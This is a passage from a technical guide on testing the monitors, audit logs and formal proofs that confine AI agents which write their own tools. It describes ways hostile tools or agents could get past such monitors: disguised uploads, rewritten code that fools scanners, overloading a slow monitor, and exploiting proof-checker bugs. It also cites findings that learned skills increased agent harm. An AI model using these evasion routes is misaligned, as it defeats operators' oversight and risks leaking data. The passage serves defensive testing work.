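After a crash, the runtime checks how far the operation got. If it finds no stored intent, the operation never reached the outside service, except for one read-only Git check that is exempt from the protocol. If it finds an intent and can establish that dispatch never began, it cancels the operation and releases any permissions reserved for it. If the request may have gone out, the outcome stays "unknown" and the runtime doesn't resend it.

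In Zhang's runtime, a timeout or a missing reply doesn't count as evidence that nothing happened. The runtime can resolve an unknown outcome only if the developer has installed a function to do so, such as one that looks up a receipt from the service. This matters most for actions such as payments, where a second attempt could pay twice. L3M also writes to its log before it starts an effect, but Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the effect and the record of its result are still separate operations.

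In Agent libOS, the runtime never accepts evidence, such as a logged approval, as permission. The log entry for an upload records why the runtime allowed it but can't authorize another. Someone who can only write false log entries could therefore mislead a reviewer but couldn't use those entries to gain access.

Zhang doesn't claim that the records are tamper-proof. An administrator with direct database access can alter them, so the administrator is part of the trusted base. An operator who wants an outside review would have to add something like a hash chain and send the latest hash to the reviewer.

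### Labels for what a proof rests on

A record that contains only the word "proved" leaves out what the proof assumes. Each of L3M's labels names one of three foundations, and a program works out the labels from the proofs. "The kernel alone" means that Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, has checked every step. "Compiled evaluation" means that part of the proof relies on running compiled code, so the compiler has to be correct as well. A "named assumption" is a statement about the outside world that the proof takes as given.

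One of L3M's theorems is about undoing an edit. In simplified form it is

```
theorem restore_edit (h : GitReturnsStoredBytes) :
    restored_file = original_file
```

The assumption `h` is that Git, which stores the old version, returns the same bytes it received. L3M lists the observations that would show such an assumption to be false, so a reviewer can test it.

The label describes the proof, but a reviewer also needs to know how much the theorem covers:

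| Guarantee | Rests on | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| L3M creates a token only for a permission in the grant | The kernel | Whether code can forge a token |
| A file tool can't name a path outside its folders | The kernel | Links that lead elsewhere, which L3M checks when the tool runs |
| Undoing an edit restores the old file | The kernel and the assumption about Git | Effects that have already left the machine |

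A reviewer doesn't have to rely on a single kernel. According to the Lean manual, the core theory is simple enough for other people to write independent checkers. But an independent checker would also accept the weakened version of `no_leak`, which could still be labeled "the kernel alone".

### The record for one admission of `weekly_summary`

Here is what the harness could store when it admits the corrected tool. The identifiers are invented and the hashes shortened.

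```
entry             412
time              24 November 2026, 09:00:07 UTC
event             admission of a new tool
tool              weekly_summary, second version
code hash         7c1e...a9d4
library           file and upload library 2.0, hash 03bb...51f0
author            reporting agent, model version M-6
declared effects  read project/ except customers.csv
                  upload to reports.example
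grant             G-17: read and write project/
                  upload to reports.example
policy            P-3, version 2:
                  no upload after a read of customers.csv
monitor           version 1.4, hash e2f8...0b36
contract          C-2, hash 90aa...17ce
checkers          effect analyser 1.3, hash 5d70...c812
                  contract verifier 4.2, hash b94e...6a05
results           effects within grant: yes
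                  contract proved: yes
proof assumes     the contracts of read and upload are true
verdict           admitted; monitor must be "clean" before each call
approved by       automatic rule A-1; no person reviewed the tool
previous hash     1f63...88be
signature         admission service, key K-2
```

Later entries record what the tool did:

| Entry | Time | Event | Monitor state | Outcome |
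|---|---|---|---|---|
| 431 | 27 Nov, 16:00:01 | call to the tool with code hash 7c1e...a9d4 | clean | started |
| 432–433 | 27 Nov, 16:00:01 | reads of `sales.csv` and `stock.csv` | clean | committed |
| 434 | 27 Nov, 16:00:02 | intent to upload 1,840 bytes, hash 44d9...e07b, to `reports.example` | clean | pending |
| 435 | 27 Nov, 16:00:03 | outcome of entry 434 | clean | committed, receipt R-881 |
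| 502 | 4 Dec, 16:00:02 | intent to upload 1,912 bytes, hash 8a15...3c90, to `reports.example` | clean | pending |
| 503 | 4 Dec, 16:04:40 | outcome of entry 502, after a crash | clean | unknown |

Like Metere's evidence bundle for skills, this record lets a reviewer repeat the checks. The reviewer can hash the stored code, run the same versions of both checkers on it, and apply the policy to each action again. To check whether anyone has rewritten the log, the reviewer recomputes the chain and compares it with the hashes received each evening. This requires the operator to keep the tool, its library, the contract, the policy and the old versions of the checkers, because nobody can recover a file from its hash.

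The outcome of the 4 December upload is unknown, but the policy permitted the upload either way because the monitor was in the state "clean" when the harness prepared it. A reviewer can check the reporting server's log to find out whether the report arrived.

A reviewer can also use that log to check whether the harness's records are complete. Suppose it shows an upload from the agent's machine on 2 December that the harness has no entry for. Either the upload bypassed the monitor or someone removed the record. The operator can no longer claim that the harness's records are complete, and nobody can tell whether the policy held that day until they find out what the upload contained.

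File reads are harder to check because no outside company receives a record of them. If a tool read `customers.csv` without the monitor detecting it, the state would stay "clean" and every later entry would look correct. The reviewer therefore has to rely on evidence that the monitor intercepts every route to the file.

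## Test the enforcement with hostile and faulty tools

Part of that evidence has to come from trying to get past the monitor, because a proof covers only a model of the system. The model leaves out the trusted base, which includes the operating system, the compiler and the sandbox, and a bug there can break the policy even if the proof is correct.

In an experiment from April 2026, such bugs turned up outside the verified code. AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compression program, in Lean, and had proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent then ran the program more than 105 million times on random and malformed inputs, a method called fuzzing. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive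 headers, which nobody had verified, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. When allocating memory for a file, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. For the largest size a 64-bit number can express, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads the file into them. L3M and Tether's monitor depend on the same runtime.

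Proof checkers have bugs too. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2, from July 2026, report one that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that one forged proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda, so using two checkers helps less against an attacker than against honest mistakes.

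The step from proof to running code is another weak point. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that if the compiler for a verified language such as Dafny silently produces wrong code, neither code review nor verification detects it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives an extreme case. For one unusual input, Lean's logical definition of a text function returned an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole text. The company's researchers used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions did show that it relied on compiled code, and L3M's label "compiled evaluation" records this dependence.

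### Four tests for the reporting agent

The customer file in these tests should contain invented names, so that a failure harms nobody.

| Test | What the operator does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile modules | Submits the original `weekly_summary`, a version that disguises its upload command, and one that sends to `backup.example` | The admission check rejects the tool, or the monitor blocks its upload |
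| Random programs | Moves customer rows through random chains of copies, pipes and links, then uploads the result | The monitor registers every read of the file and refuses the upload |
| Comparison with the specification | Gives the running monitor and its formal automaton the same random sequences of effects | Both give the same verdict and reach the same state after every step |
| Deliberate faults | Stops the monitor, or crashes the harness during an upload | No upload goes ahead without the monitor, and the harness doesn't resend the interrupted one |

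### Hostile modules

Rejecting a hostile tool is weak evidence that enforcement works if the tool would never have worked anyway. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, therefore includes a generated skill only if it shows the expected harmful behaviour in a sandbox.

The test set also needs harmless tools, because a check that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the hostile ones. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

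| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, default | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 |
| The team's own system | 68 | 5 |

Their system runs each skill in a sandbox that blocks dangerous actions and records the attempts. A language model then weighs this evidence together with the skill's text and code. Most of the improvement came from running the skill. But Truong-Le and colleagues warn that one clean run doesn't show that a skill is harmless, because the agent in the sandbox decides which parts of the skill to try.

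Attackers can also rewrite a tool's code without changing what it does. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports that some scanners stopped recognising harmful skills after such rewrites. Another scanner, SkillSpector, still flagged all of them, but it also flagged 80–93% of the harmless ones. SkillSentry runs the same task with and without the skill and looks for harmful effects that appear only with it. For `weekly_summary`, the operator could prepare the Friday report both ways and compare the uploads.

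The system can still stop a hostile tool that passes the admission check. L3M, for example, stops the version that sends to `backup.example` only when the tool runs. The operator should record which layer stopped each tool. If the monitor alone stopped most of them, a single bug in the monitor could allow a leak.

### Random programs

Sistla and colleagues used random chains of file operations to look for effects that Tether misses. Each chain ends in an action, such as an upload, for which the policy's decision depends on a label, so losing the label along the way can change that decision.

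The number of runs matters less than what the generator produces. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, discuss a common way to generate a random whole number. The program stops at 0 with probability ½, and otherwise generates another number in the same way and adds 1. If a tester chose the number of copies in a chain like this, the probability of at least *k* copies would be

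1/2ᵏ.

About one chain in 1,000 would have ten or more copies, and about one in a billion would have 30 or more. A monitor that lost the label after 30 copies would almost certainly pass a million such tests.

Ng and colleagues built a Lean library for proving that a test generator produces a given feature with probability at least *p*. The chance that *N* independent tests all lack the feature is then at most (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For *p* = 1% and 1,000 tests, this upper bound is about 0.004%.

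### The monitor against its specification

Amazon uses this kind of comparison for Cedar, the policy language in its gateway for agents' tool calls. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the program that decides whether to allow a request. Cedar's developers prove theorems about a short model written in Lean, while customers use a much longer program written in Rust. Nobody has proved that the two agree, so a test system sends both the same random policies and requests and reports any difference. The tests run every day for six hours each, and most get through millions of inputs.

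Writing the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing found 21 more. Ten of the 21 came from comparing the Rust version with the Lean model, and the rest from testing general properties of the Rust code. In one case, the Rust version accepted network addresses containing octal (base 8) numbers, but the Lean model rejected them.

If a program generates test policies and requests independently, most policies refer to things that don't exist, and the tests mainly exercise the error handling. The team therefore generated a description of the data first, then policies and requests to fit it. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". A further generator reduced this to 9.7%.

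The random tests also missed bugs. One bug made the policy validator run forever on inputs so rare that the tests never produced them. The team found it while proving that the validator always finishes. Other bugs involved malformed policies, which the test generators could not produce.

The reporting agent's automaton has only two states and three kinds of effect, so a tester can check all six combinations. It is harder to test whether the monitor recognises the customer file under another name, such as a link, so the random sequences should vary the names. This comparison can't reveal a mistake in the specification. For example, both versions would let the agent upload `customers_old.csv`.

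Comparing implementations is also useful for verified code. Keel's proof doesn't cover everything Keel depends on, such as the C compiler, so Cai and colleagues ran 64 million altered certificates through both Keel and the older checker and compared the results.

### Crashes and a missing monitor

Zhang tested Agent libOS by crashing it at six points in its procedure for outside actions. A separate ledger recorded what the outside service received, since the runtime's own log might lack a duplicate request. To pass, a case had to show after a restart that the service had received the request at most once, that any action with an unknown outcome waited for an operator, and that a second restart left the records unchanged. All six cases passed.

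For the reporting agent, the most revealing moment to stop the monitor is after a tool has read `customers.csv` and before it uploads anything. The upload must fail both while the monitor is down and after it restarts. The restart tests whether the monitor saved its state, because without a record of the read, it would allow the tool to upload the customers' names.

A slow monitor is a similar fault. If the harness allows an action whenever the monitor takes too long to respond, an agent could get past the monitor by keeping it busy. In their evaluation, Sistla and colleagues rightly counted a run in which Tether's tracing timed out as one that Tether had allowed.

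### Removing a check on purpose

A clean result is informative only if the tests would have detected a broken monitor. Zhang's main suite has 33 scripted tasks, some of which register new tools, activate skills or start child agents. Zhang ran it on the full Agent libOS, on versions with one protection removed, and on a simple wrapper around the tools:

| Version | Unauthorised effects, of all effects that took place | Safe tasks, of 33 |
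|---|---|---|
| Full Agent libOS | 0 of 119 | 33 |
| Without separation between agents' memory | 2 of 121 | 31 |
| Without limits on child agents' permissions | 1 of 120 | 32 |
| Without approval at the point of the effect | 0 of 118 | 33 |
| Simple wrapper | 20 of 29 | 13 |

The suite easily distinguishes Agent libOS from the wrapper but is much less sensitive to a single missing protection. Without the approval step, the safety results were still perfect, although one task no longer succeeded. Either other checks blocked the same effects or no safety test depended on approval, so the perfect score is not evidence that the approval step works.

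### What zero failures in 119 cases supports

Suppose each trial fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Zhou uses this formula for replayed prompts, with α = 0.05. For *n* = 119, it gives a bound of about 2.5%. For larger *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, so showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

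The 119 cases in Zhang's tests are effects that took place, and most were probably ordinary permitted work rather than attacks. The wrapper's results suggest the suite contains about 20 forbidden effects that a weak system would let through. With *n* = 20, the bound is 13.9%. Neither figure is a real confidence bound for Agent libOS, because Zhang wrote the tasks instead of sampling them at random from real use, and several effects can belong to one task. Zhang says the results describe only the cases checked and don't estimate the risk in open use.

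Even a proper random sample wouldn't bound the success rate of an attacker. The bound is an average over cases drawn in the same way as the tests, and an attacker chooses the case. Suppose one in 1,000 possible tools can get past the monitor. An attacker who tries 1,000 at random and can see the results succeeds with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and one who already knows about the gap needs a single attempt. Tether's early problem with hard links was a gap of this kind.

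Tests against attackers should therefore let the attacker adapt, as in Sistla and colleagues' experiment with an attacking model. Developers can then fix the specific fault that each successful attack reveals and add the attack to a permanent set of tests. The Cedar team keeps a reduced set of its random inputs and runs them on every change. These runs have caught bugs in new features before the daily run.

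### False refusals

If a monitor often blocks harmless work, the operator will be tempted to add exceptions or switch it off. Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests with one extra web address showed that wider grants are dangerous even with a perfect monitor.

Most alarms will be false even with a fairly accurate check, because real attacks are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 skills are malicious and the scanners perform as they did for Truong-Le and colleagues. Cisco's default scanner would flag about nine of the ten, along with about 545 harmless skills, so 98% of its alarms would be false. The team's own system would flag eight or nine malicious skills and about 83 harmless ones, so 91% of its alarms would be false.

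Safety and usefulness results are therefore misleading when reported separately. One of Zhang's comparison systems, which blocked whole categories of tools, refused 15 of 24 permitted effects and still let 20 forbidden ones through. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, learning skills improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of 21 combinations, but it also increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. A test report should include at least these figures:

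- the number of hostile cases, how the testers chose them, and how many led to a forbidden effect
- the share of harmless actions that the system refused
- the share of tasks completed with and without the restrictions, which fell by about a third when L3M lost its shell
- the number of approvals people had to give
- the runs that the testers left out or could not classify, with the reasons

Zhang's scoring treats a result as invalid if the outcome of an effect is unknown. Counting unknown outcomes as safe would let a system improve its score by losing records.

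### Benchmarks in which agents make tools

By late 2026, some benchmarks had agents create tools or skills during the test. Mao and colleagues' SkillMisevo-Bench has 525 tasks in which agents save and reuse skills. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a test similar to Shao and colleagues' pairs of tasks.

Both measure how the agent behaves, not whether an outside monitor still enforces a fixed policy each time the agent adds a tool. No established benchmark seems to test this. Zhang's suite comes closest because its tasks register and run new tools, but its plans are scripted, so no model creates a tool that the tester hadn't thought of.

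SkillMisevo-Bench would be a good starting point because it can already trace harm to a saved skill, but its scoring would have to change. It uses language models to judge whether a run was harmful, and in a sample of 450 runs, an independent judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers 93.6% of the time. That is too imprecise for testing a monitor that should fail in far fewer than 1% of cases. Instead, a recorder outside the agent could list every file read and every upload, and a program could check the list against the policy.

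### Signs of failure in daily use

Some failures appear only after the tests are over. One sign is an upload that appears in the reporting server's log but not in the harness's. Another is a tool whose hash isn't in the admission records, which means code got in without a check. In either case, the operator should stop all uploads until someone finds the cause.

A sudden lack of refusals is harder to interpret. Suppose the monitor normally refuses about five requests a week, at random times. A week with none then has a probability of about

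e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7%.

If the monitor refuses nothing in the week after an update, the update may have disconnected it. The agent may also have learned to avoid forbidden requests, or had different work. The operator can check whether the monitor still works by running a harmless test tool once a day and after every update. The tool reads an invented customer file and tries to upload it. The monitor should refuse each time, and if an upload succeeds, the harness should block all further uploads.
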